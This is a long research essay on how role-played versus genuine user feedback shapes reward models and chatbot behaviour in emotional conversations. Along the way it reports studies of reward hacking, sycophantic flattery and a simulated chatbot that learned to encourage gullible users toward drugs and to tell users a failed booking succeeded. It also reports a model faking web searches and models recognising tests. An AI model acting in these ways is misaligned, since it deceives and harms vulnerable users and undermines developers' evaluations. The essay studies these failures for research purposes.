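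Reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) attributes much of this loss to insufficiently diverse training data. It cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some words in the replies at random. Random replacement is a crude change, and it doesn't resemble the difference between an actor's message and a mourner's.

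*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the classifier meant to catch unsafe messages from Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The classifier's training data predated the chatbot's public release and came largely from crowdworkers' conversations. It scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on three test sets collected from crowdworkers, but only 51 on conversations with the public. Retraining it with labeled examples from the public conversations raised that score to 98. The improvement overstates the difference between the two kinds of conversation, because the original classifier had already filtered the chatbot's messages, so any unsafe ones that reached the public were those it had missed.

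Public conversations also seem to cover a wider range of requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 500 requests from each of several collections and measured how much the requests within each differed in meaning. The average distance was 0.865 for WildChat and 0.751 for Anthropic's crowdworker data. HelpSteer2, another collection of annotated feedback, scored 0.848, so a dataset labeled by hired raters need not be narrow. An average distance also can't show whether a dataset contains a particular kind of request, such as the indirect one about sleeping pills.

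At the extreme, training on one kind of request can damage performance on another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model that received the same questions after one of two marker phrases. Further training with one phrase reduced its performance with the other to zero. They designed the model to fail this way, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely. This failure would matter most for a model that can tell acted conversations from genuine ones, because the acting could then work like a marker phrase.

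### When training exploits the reward model

A reward model that scores nearly all existing replies correctly may still score some replies too high that nobody has written yet. Training searches for high-scoring replies, so it tends to find the overrated ones. The score then keeps rising while the replies stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

This happens even when raters have no shared bias. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters, so that they knew the true value of every reply. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices, some with random errors added. The improvement that training could achieve grew roughly with

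√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move the language model from its original behavior. A small K limits the improvement however much data there is. If K is too large for the data, training starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Because of the logarithm, adding data helps only slowly. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the possible improvement by only about 41%, and that assumes the errors average out. In terms of the model above, Aouad and colleagues studied noise and left out d(x, y). If the raters share a bias, more comparisons bring the reward model closer to the stand-ins' ranking, and a developer who allows a larger K because the dataset is larger will move the language model further toward that ranking.

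In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report over-optimization in a setting close to the mourner's. At the health company Sword Health, they trained a language model to write a counselor's next reply, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising throughout training, but the score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health support conversations, rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

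After training, the share of the model's replies beginning with "Okay" had risen from almost none to about 60%. One "Okay" is harmless, and a psychologist comparing two replies might well prefer the one that has it, but comparing two replies can't show that a patient will be tired of it by the tenth. Most of the decline in the model's score was in communication, which fell from 3.29 at the best point to an average of 2.52 late in training, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

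The researchers reduced the problem by having another language model read samples of the replies every few steps and write penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to favor. The final score with this method was 3.80. Training on longer conversations with a simulated user did not prevent the problem, and neither did retraining the reward model on the habits that the researchers had found. The penalty method can catch a visible habit like "Okay", but it would be less likely to catch a bias against asking about suicide, because replies that offer only sympathy and advice can each look reasonable.

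Nothing in the study suggests that the decline happened because the psychologists were observers, and a reward model trained on patients' own choices might have been just as easy to exploit. Learned rewards are generally vulnerable to over-optimization. Acted feedback adds to this problem by introducing errors in a consistent direction, which are easier to find during training.

### No matched comparison

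Researchers could measure how much acted feedback changes a trained model by training two copies of the same model, one on acted feedback and one on genuine feedback, and having genuine users judge both. The two sets of feedback would have equal numbers of comparisons and raters. No published study appears to have done this, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could be negligible for some tasks and serious for others.

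The BlenderBot 3 study comes closest to comparing reward models trained on feedback from genuine and role-played users. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users and another on 22,928 judgments by crowdworkers who had read messages from the same public conversations. The model trained on users' reactions predicted the test labels with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for the model trained on crowdworkers' judgments. Adding users' reactions to the crowdworkers' judgments, after removing unreliable users, raised accuracy to 89.2%.

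Crowdworkers' feedback gave better results with a quarter of the data, but the test labels also came from crowdworkers, so this does not show that their feedback is better. A reward model that had learned exactly what users like would have been marked wrong wherever users and crowdworkers disagree. The conversations were also genuine in both cases, so the comparison does not measure the effect of acted requests.

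Other studies train on genuine feedback without a matched comparison. Peng and colleagues compared their reward models with conventional ones that differed in size, design and training data. Theirs did better on the hardest part of a test of ignoring superficial features such as length (69.7% against 62.8% for the best conventional model), but worse on another widely used test (86.0% against up to 95.1%). They also found that, with the amount of data held constant, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. A fair comparison of genuine and acted feedback would have to control for the number of people giving it, because there are usually far fewer stand-ins than users. Jin and colleagues compared their method mainly with other ways of using the same users' conversations.

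The choice of judge could decide the outcome of a matched study. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend collected real conversations in which a user had pointed out a problem with a reply, and had language models revise the reply with and without seeing the complaint. They selected the cases in which only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, and asked a stronger language model which revision was better. It chose the successful revision in 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions and in 54% when a small one had.

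These percentages are uncertain because a language model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on the real conversations. In a second experiment, the researchers planted the errors themselves, and agreement was high. The judge still chose the corrected reply only 54.6% of the time for the large model, compared with 80.9% for the small one. If genuine feedback mainly teaches a model things that other language models fail to detect, a matched study with a language model as judge could find no benefit where users would find a large one.

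## What genuine users reward in emotional conversations

Genuine users should be the judges in a matched study only if their choices are the right standard. A person in distress can like a reply that they later regret, or one that leaves them worse off without their noticing. When stand-ins and genuine users disagree, a developer needs to decide whether the feedback should measure immediate approval, later endorsement, or welfare before calling the stand-ins wrong.

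Suppose a mourner is furious with a brother who stayed away while their mother was dying, and at three in the morning asks a chatbot to help write him a message. One reply agrees that the brother behaved unforgivably and drafts the message. Another acknowledges the anger and suggests waiting until morning. The mourner may prefer the first reply at the time and wish by noon that they had waited. They may also never regret sending the message. If the brother stops speaking to them, they may take that as proof that he deserved it, even though they have lost the only other person who misses their mother as they do.

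### Regret and the lack of it

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of harm in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Automated classifiers flagged conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace users' own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the flagged ones had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

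In some conversations, harm seemed to have already happened, and the ratings depended on whether the user had noticed. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a partner or relative a message the chatbot had drafted. These users often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, for example that intelligence agencies were watching them. Most of those users showed no regret and kept believing.

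Asking people again a week later would therefore reveal the regretted message but probably not the false belief. Later endorsement is a better guide to welfare than immediate approval only if the person has since learned what effect the advice had.

The low ratings after regretted actions are partly a result of the method, because the classifiers used regret as one of the signs of such cases. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

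Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model select among them. Selecting from more replies barely changed the share of selected replies that took over the user's judgment. Training a reward model for more than user approval does not necessarily make this problem worse, but this model did little to reduce it.

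### Imagined and real quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to flattery when they imagine a quarrel and when they discuss one of their own. It is one of the few studies in which both groups answered the same questions about AI replies. A preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) covers two of the three experiments and describes their procedures more fully.

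In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had blamed the poster, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants imagined being the poster and read one AI reply, which either affirmed what the poster had done or said it was wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and answered questions from the poster's point of view. Another 801 people did much the same in a second experiment, except that the researchers told half of them a person had written the reply.

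For the live experiment, the researchers recruited people who remembered a conflict very similar to one of four types, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. In the final sample, 800 participants discussed their own conflict with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

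The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, after an affirming AI than after a disapproving one.

| Measure | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
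| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The imagined quarrels gave the right direction on every measure but exaggerated the effect on people's judgment. People's belief that they were right rose one and a half to two times as much as in the live chats, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell two to almost three times as much. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Ratings of the AI were closer to those in the live chats, and the first experiment's results for quality and return visits did not differ significantly from the live ones. The imagined quarrels were therefore a better guide to how much people would like a reply than to how much it would influence them.

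Besides whether the conflict was real or imagined, the experiments differed in how much participants knew about it and how ambiguous it was. Participants who read about a quarrel knew only a few paragraphs about it, so the AI's verdict was a large part of the information they had. People discussing their own conflict had their memories and had probably made up their minds long before. Working back from the reported percentages gives an average rating of about 4.2 out of 7 for their own behavior even after a disapproving AI, compared with 3.3 in the first imagined version. Outsiders had also blamed the poster in the imagined quarrels, whereas the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chats.

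In all three experiments, people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologize or make amends. Participants often called the affirming AI "objective" or "fair", and in the live chats they did so about as often as participants who talked to the disapproving one. They may not have recognized the flattery, and if so, they could not have corrected for it in their ratings.

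The preference was modest. A rough calculation from the published confidence interval suggests that, about 59% of the time, a random participant from the affirming live chats would rate the AI higher than a random participant from the disapproving ones would. But training on a preference of about that size can make a model give the preferred response almost every time, as in the idealized example of the direct question about suicide.

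Two features of the design limit what the results can show about harm. The experiments had no neutral AI because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap could therefore come from the disapproving AI making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the wrong, and a participant who had done nothing wrong had no reason to apologize. The evidence for harm is stronger for the imagined quarrels, where outsiders had read the account and blamed the poster.

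### Training a chatbot on approval

Before these experiments, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had explored what training on users' approval might do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Simulated users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent approved when the chatbot encouraged them to act on the urge, while the others approved of sound advice.

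The chatbot learned to encourage gullible users and advise the others properly, even when only 2% of users were gullible. With so few, its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from before training. Such tests average over many ordinary conversations and can easily miss behavior that depends on a few signs of weakness in the user.

The researchers had limited success in preventing this. Replacing up to three-quarters of the training data with existing safety datasets did little to change the chatbot's behavior in the therapy conversations. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better but had side effects. In a travel-booking task where the booking tool failed, the original chatbot had learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. A chatbot trained on the filtered conversations instead learned to talk users out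 of booking.

No real person gave any of this feedback. The researchers decided that gullible users would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the experiments show how training can exploit such approval but not how common that approval is. Williams and colleagues also explain that hired observers are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually knows nothing about the observer who will judge its reply, and can only learn tricks that work on observers in general. A rater who also writes the messages reveals something about themselves, but if that rater is a role-player, much of this belongs to an invented character. The model can exploit the character's weaknesses only if the role-player rewards what such a person would reward.

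Five months later, a milder problem appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed the checks the company relied on most. Automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These users, who had needs of their own, seemed to like the update, and by the standard of immediate approval it was an improvement.

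Before release, some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and did not explicitly mention flattery. OpenAI says it had to choose between these impressions and the favorable test results, and that it released the update because users liked it.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later said that several changes together, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company published no experiment separating the effect of these ratings from that of the other changes.

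OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let interested users try some models early and comment on them directly.

The episode is a good argument for listening to people who do not need the answer, but it is a single case, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Genuine users also helped to expose the problem. A small sample of users had clicked their approval, but the company reversed course after a weekend of monitoring that included feedback on the full release, which a much larger number of people were using in their own lives.

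The update confirmed the general worry about training on approval, but OpenAI's account contains no sign that its model singled out vulnerable people, as the model in Williams and colleagues' simulation had. Sharma and colleagues later found from ratings that some real users do approve of conversations that could harm them, which Williams and colleagues had to assume.

### Effects that build up over weeks

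A thumbs-up applies to one reply or one conversation, while dependence on a chatbot develops over many conversations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

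People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the study, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The researchers did not assign the amount of time, so loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it by the end. Developers would normally see trust in a chatbot as a good sign, and Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the affirming AI more. A user who trusts the chatbot and rates it highly could therefore be benefiting from it or becoming dependent on it, and developers could not tell which from the rating alone.

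In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT researchers (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations from ordinary use and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average over all users could easily hide harm to such a small group. If an update slightly pleased 98% of users and made the other 2% dependent, its average rating would go up, especially if the dependent users liked it too.

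In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it, and had underestimated how much it would help. Loneliness also fell in the control group, but on four of the seven days people who had just used the chatbot were significantly less lonely than the controls. These results are compatible with the four-week study, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a month. A rating given right after the conversation would mostly reflect that short-term relief.

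Usage figures have a similar weakness, because a user could keep coming back to a chatbot that they no longer enjoy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomized trials that vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user, and distinguishes liking a chatbot from wanting it. Return visits measure wanting, even if a company treats them as a sign of satisfaction.

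### Who leaves feedback

Even if immediate approval were the right target, developers would not observe it for most users. Suppose 1,000 people write that they no longer see the point of getting up, and the chatbot asks each one whether they are thinking of suicide. Suppose also that 700 are glad it asked and 300 resent it. If 1% of the glad users and 5% of the resentful ones leave a rating, the developer receives 7 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down. Only 32% of the ratings are positive, although 70% of users approved, and collecting more ratings at the same response rates would not correct the figure.

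Phang and colleagues' survey had a similar problem. Its 4,076 responses came only from people who chose to answer a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, while the voice feature under study was at first available only on phones. Even if every user gave feedback, the ratings could cluster near the top of the scale, as patients' ratings of their own doctors do.

Developers can also look for feedback in what users write next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled each user message after the first in about 100 conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection made on a website where people compare chatbots. More than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, nearly all of it negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Users who are satisfied, or who give up and close the window, don't leave this kind of feedback.

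The praise was a poor guide to good behavior. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones, and in the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise a chatbot for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users praised the chatbot to encourage it to break its rules. Automated labeling adds further errors, since GPT-4o mini agreed with the human labels of praise, complaint or neither for only 55% of messages.

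Liu and colleagues then trained models on replies rewritten to address users' complaints. The models improved on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the complaints are more useful than these results suggest. When they gave a large language model the user's complaint, it fixed the problem in 89% of real conversations, compared with 70% when it had to guess what was wrong. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

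They had first removed about half of the complaints, because other people asking the same question would not share them. One came from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it had to be vegan. This filter is reasonable for recipes but would be hard to apply to conversations about grief. If a mourner objects to the phrase "passed away", the objection might be personal, or many mourners might share it but few bother to type it.

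### The case for distance

People who do not need comfort can more easily notice when a reply offers little besides comfort. The testers who sensed something wrong with GPT-4o had this advantage, which is also one reason to have clinicians review replies to people in crisis.

A rater's distance from the situation also depends on the question they are asked. Forum readers who judged the four quarrels blamed the poster. Cheng and colleagues' participants read edited versions of the same posts, imagined being the poster, and gave higher ratings to the reply that took the poster's side. Neither group had anything at stake. The comparison suggests, but does not establish, that asking raters to imagine being the user gives them some of the user's liking for flattery without the user's knowledge of the situation. The evidence is limited because the forum readers judged a quarrel rather than a reply,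 and the researchers had chosen these posts because readers blamed the poster.

If so, having someone other than the writer judge the replies would do little to prevent flattery if that person has to pretend to be the writer, as InstructGPT's contractors did. To detect flattery, raters would need to be asked a different question, such as whether the reply tells the user anything they need to know but may not want to hear.

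Raters who ask that question can make the opposite mistake and treat warmth as a fault. People who are calm tend to underestimate how much rejection hurts, so ordinary comfort may look excessive to them. In the four-week study, at a given amount of use, people who used the engaging voice were slightly less dependent than those who used text, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale, while those who used the neutral voice were less dependent by only 0.07. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more compulsive use than text. A rater worried about dependence might still have preferred the neutral voice, because the researchers had designed it to be more professional.

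These differences are small, and automated classifiers flagged the engaging voice for ignoring the user's boundaries in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. The results are a reason not to mark a reply down just because it is warm, though they do not show that warmer is always better.

Directness is just as easy to misjudge. Sharma and colleagues used classifiers to look for conversations in which the chatbot called a partner abusive or told the user to leave. Such a verdict is often unwise because the chatbot has heard only one side. But some users in the study described domestic violence, including strangulation, and Sharma and colleagues write that immediate safety should come first in a crisis. A rater who always penalized firm instructions would mark down the reply such a user might most need. The rater might instead prefer a reply asking the user to consider the partner's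 point of view, which could help repair an ordinary quarrel but could persuade someone in danger to stay.

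## How to test and correct role-played feedback

Researchers could measure how often stand-ins make such mistakes by asking them to judge replies that a genuine user has already judged. This requires conversations that users agree to share and in which they chose between two replies.

### The same pair, judged by users and stand-ins

Suppose a chatbot company wants to run this test on conversations about bereavement. It asks people for permission when they sign up, long before most of them need help. When a mourner later asks about sleep, the chatbot shows two replies side by side in random order, and the mourner marks one as much better or slightly better, or both as about the same. A few days later, the company shows the mourner the same conversation and replies, hides the earlier choice, and asks again.

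Stand-ins then read the conversation up to the same point and choose between the same replies without knowing which one the mourner chose. Some imagine being the mourner, while others say which reply would be better for the mourner, because the two questions can have different answers. Role-players can take part only if they act out the recorded conversation, because writing their own messages would lead to different replies.

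*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes close to the users' half of this test. The researchers had 87 people run a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to extract their recent queries. Language models wrote two new replies to each query, one with remembered facts about the person and one without. Participants chose the reply they would rather receive, and no one else judged the pairs. The participants were paid, and many may no longer have needed the answer, but the queries and circumstances were their own.

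Ten participants repeated 75 of their judgments three days later and picked the same reply 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called a reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This inconsistency limits how often any stand-in can match their choices. If each choice matches the person's settled preference with probability 0.8 and slips are independent, two choices by the same person agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A stand-in who always knew the settled preference would match a single recorded choice 80% of the time, and one who slipped as often as the user would match it 68% of the time. Stand-ins who agreed with users 65% of the time would therefore do almost as well as the users themselves. With so few repeated judgments, though, the true rate of self-agreement could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

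The delayed judgment can also show whether users reconsidered. If they switch only because of accidental errors, about as many will switch from reply A to reply B as from B to A. If many more switch away from the flattering reply than toward it, they have probably reconsidered. The company should keep both choices because the later one isn't automatically right, since after a few days the mourner may have forgotten how bad the night was.

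A single agreement rate for all conversations could hide poor agreement in the cases that matter most. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers talk to a chatbot about an emotional experience of their own or an assigned topic such as the piano. The workers rated how much they liked each conversation, and three outsiders rated 96 of them "as if they were the users". Users' and outsiders' ratings correlated at 0.35 for informational conversations but only 0.14 for emotional ones, which is not significantly different from zero.

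With about 50 conversations of each kind, the difference between 0.14 and 0.35 could be due to chance. The outsiders also agreed poorly with one another, which lowers both correlations. Estimating an agreement rate of 70% to within ten points takes about 80 pairs, so a larger test that did this for each combination of four topics and three levels of emotional intensity would need almost 1,000. The users should rate the intensity themselves, since stand-ins may misjudge it.

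### Correcting the average with a paired sample

If a company's thousands of role-played labels turn out to be biased, it can still use them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine many cheap, possibly wrong labels with a few trusted ones. The method was designed for machine-learning predictions, but role-players' choices can take their place.

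Suppose stand-ins judge 10,000 pairs of replies to genuine requests. In each pair, reply A asks about the user's feelings and reply B gives advice. The stand-ins choose A in 62% of pairs. For 400 pairs picked at random from the same pool, the company also has the user's own choice. In those 400, stand-ins chose A 60% of the time and users 48%, so the stand-ins' figure is 12 points too high. The method subtracts this error from the result for the whole pool:

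corrected share = 62% − (60% − 48%) = 50%

The correction has a cost, because the company estimates the error from only 400 pairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the result:

standard error = √(variance of (acted − genuine) / 400 + variance of acted / 10,000)

A choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0. If stand-ins and users disagree on 30% of the paired cases, the 12-point gap means that stand-ins chose A and users chose B in 21% of all pairs, and the reverse happened in 9%. The variance of the difference is 0.30 − 0.12² = 0.286, and the standard error is about 2.7 points. The users' 48% alone has a standard error of 2.5 points, so adding the 10,000 acted labels made the estimate slightly less precise.

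If the two groups disagree on only 14% of pairs, the same calculation gives 1.8 points. The company would need about 740 genuine labels to match that precision without the role-played ones. The gap between the averages is 12 points in both cases, but precision depends on how often individual choices differ, because frequent disagreement makes the error hard to estimate from a small sample. In this example, the method is as precise as using the genuine labels alone when the groups disagree on about 25% of pairs.

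That standard is hard to meet in conversations with a chatbot. Users in the memory study contradicted their own earlier choice in 32% of cases. By the calculation above, even a stand-in who knew every user's settled preference would disagree with a fifth of the users' recorded choices, so using the stand-in would reduce the standard error only from 2.5 points to about 2.3.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that controls how much the acted labels count. A weight of 0 ignores them, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. The best weight is higher when acted and genuine choices are more closely related.

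| Pairs on which stand-ins and users disagree | Genuine labels only | Basic correction | Tuned correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 points | 2.7 points | 2.3 points | 0.41 |
| 14% | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.7 points | 0.73 |

Tuning turns the loss at 30% into a small gain. It also changes the corrected share to 48.8% with a weight of 0.41 and 49.5% with a weight of 0.73, because the method relies more on the users' own 48%.

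The company has to estimate the best weight from the same small paired sample, and can get it wrong. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that tuning the weight can then do worse than using the genuine labels alone. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between substitute and genuine labels is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. The threshold is 0.05 for 400 pairs and 0.24 for 20. If outsiders' ratings of emotional conversations really have a correlation of 0.14 with users' ratings, the company would need more than 50 paired conversations before the outsiders' ratings helped. Even with a very large paired sample, they would reduce the variance by only 2%.

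*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many trusted labels a study needs. According to the paper, researchers who count cheap labels as if they were trusted will collect too few trusted ones. A company should do this calculation for each topic it cares about, because 400 pairs may include only 20 about suicide.

The correction also requires the paired cases to be a random sample of the pool. If the 10,000 acted labels came from acted requests and the 400 pairs from genuine ones, the correction would mix differences between raters with differences between requests. The stand-ins also have to judge without seeing the users' choices. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states more generally that poor cheap labels make an estimate less precise but not invalid, provided that they are independent of the trusted data.

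Even under these conditions, the method corrects an average, not the individual acted labels. A developer can apply the same idea to training by calculating the reward model's average penalty on all the acted labels, then adjusting it by the difference between the average penalties on genuine and acted labels in the paired sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove guarantees for simpler models, such as logistic regression, but these don't extend to a large neural network. The adjustment also can't teach a model about a kind of request that is missing from the paired sample.

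### Replaying real conversations to a new model

Paired labels address the stand-ins' judgment, but acted requests can also be unrepresentative or prompt unusual replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI avoids acted requests in some of its safety tests. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the model misbehaves, for instance by deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check how well this rate predicted the model's behavior.

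The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. It compares replayed conversations with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. In 92% of cases where the frequency of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. The difficult prompts did so in 54%, little better than chance. Both figures include only the categories that the difficult prompts cover. Across all the categories the researchers tracked, the replayed conversations were right in 84% of cases.

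It was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, and it did better mainly where rates had changed substantially. In the worst case, it predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies of the model using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from technical differences between the test setup and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so older conversations were a reasonable substitute for newer ones.

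The replayed conversations also looked much less like tests than traditional evaluations did. A language model asked to tell tests from real use labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. On this and two other measures of evaluation awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat. Predictions based on its older conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. About 64% of the time, they still correctly indicated which of two models would misbehave less often.

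Replay uses requests from genuine users but doesn't collect their judgments of the new replies, because they never see them. A grader can count the false statements in a reply without knowing which reply the user would prefer. The method also leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their data, and conversations in ChatGPT's temporary mode, where someone might be more willing to write about a death.

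A company could combine replay with the paired test by generating two new replies to a real message, showing both to the person who wrote it, and having stand-ins judge a larger set of such pairs. Both replies should be new, because a user might favor one they have already seen.

### Cheaper improvements

Many developers will be unable to contact genuine users. One way to make stand-ins more like genuine users is to hire raters who have been through a similar situation. Patient advocates who had experienced medical harm were stricter than laypeople but ranked doctors in much the same order, so such raters may help little when a task has recognizable good answers.

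*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) went further by having people rate responses to cases based on their own past. The researchers surveyed people about earlier suicidal feelings or self-harm, violence by a partner, or substance misuse, and turned each person's answers into a short case description. Later, 111 of these people rated a language model's response to their own description. They rated the quality of the responses 3.70 out of 5 on average, and about 70% said they would have felt understood. But they rated the accuracy of the descriptions at only 3.16, even though the researchers had added nothing to their answers. If people find a summary of their own answers only moderately accurate, a paragraph about an invented character is unlikely to give a role-player much guidance. The study had no raters without such experience, so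 it cannot show how much the experience changes ratings.

Experience can also affect raters in more than one way. *Epidemiology of compassion*, a review, reports that nine of 13 tests linked past adversity to greater compassion. *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors* reports an experiment in which people who had lost a close relative felt less distress at others' pain than people who had not, but did not differ significantly in their concern. A rater who lost a parent years ago may therefore be kinder than other raters and calmer than the mourner, so developers should test experienced raters on paired cases too.

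Matching raters to users by age, gender and race seems to help only a little. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, and had others guess the labels. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed emotions and false guesses, raters who shared all three traits with the post's author scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two scored 0.28. Language models scored 0.40 overall, although the matched raters did as well or better at recognizing grief and sadness.

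Developers can also tell raters more about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, a language model judge scored advice 5 out of 7 for safety when given no information about the user, but scored the same advice 3 when told that the user was highly vulnerable. Adding details that people would realistically mention in their prompts did not close the gap. The study shows that context can change a rating, but because the judge was a language model, it does not show that context brings a human rater closer to the user's own view.

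Better instructions could make role-players' requests more realistic. A fixed script keeps cases comparable, but it prevents the role-player from responding to what the chatbot has just written. Unscripted role-play solves this problem, but a role-player may never bring up what the developer wants to test. This happened with simulated users in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*. The researchers wrote the severely depressed users as suicidal, but none disclosed it in any of the 48 sessions. Experts gave 44 sessions the top safety rating, although the chatbot's crisis procedure never ran.

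A compromise is to take the opening messages from a real transcript, with the user's permission and identifying details changed, and let the role-player improvise from there. The instructions can include facts to hold back at first and the kind of reply that would lead the character to reveal them. They should also vary how directly characters speak, so that some grieving characters mention the death at once and others only ask about sleeping pills. Simulated users benefited less from a real opening than from learning from whole conversations, so human role-players should probably also read complete transcripts, including ones in which the user rejects good advice or leaves.

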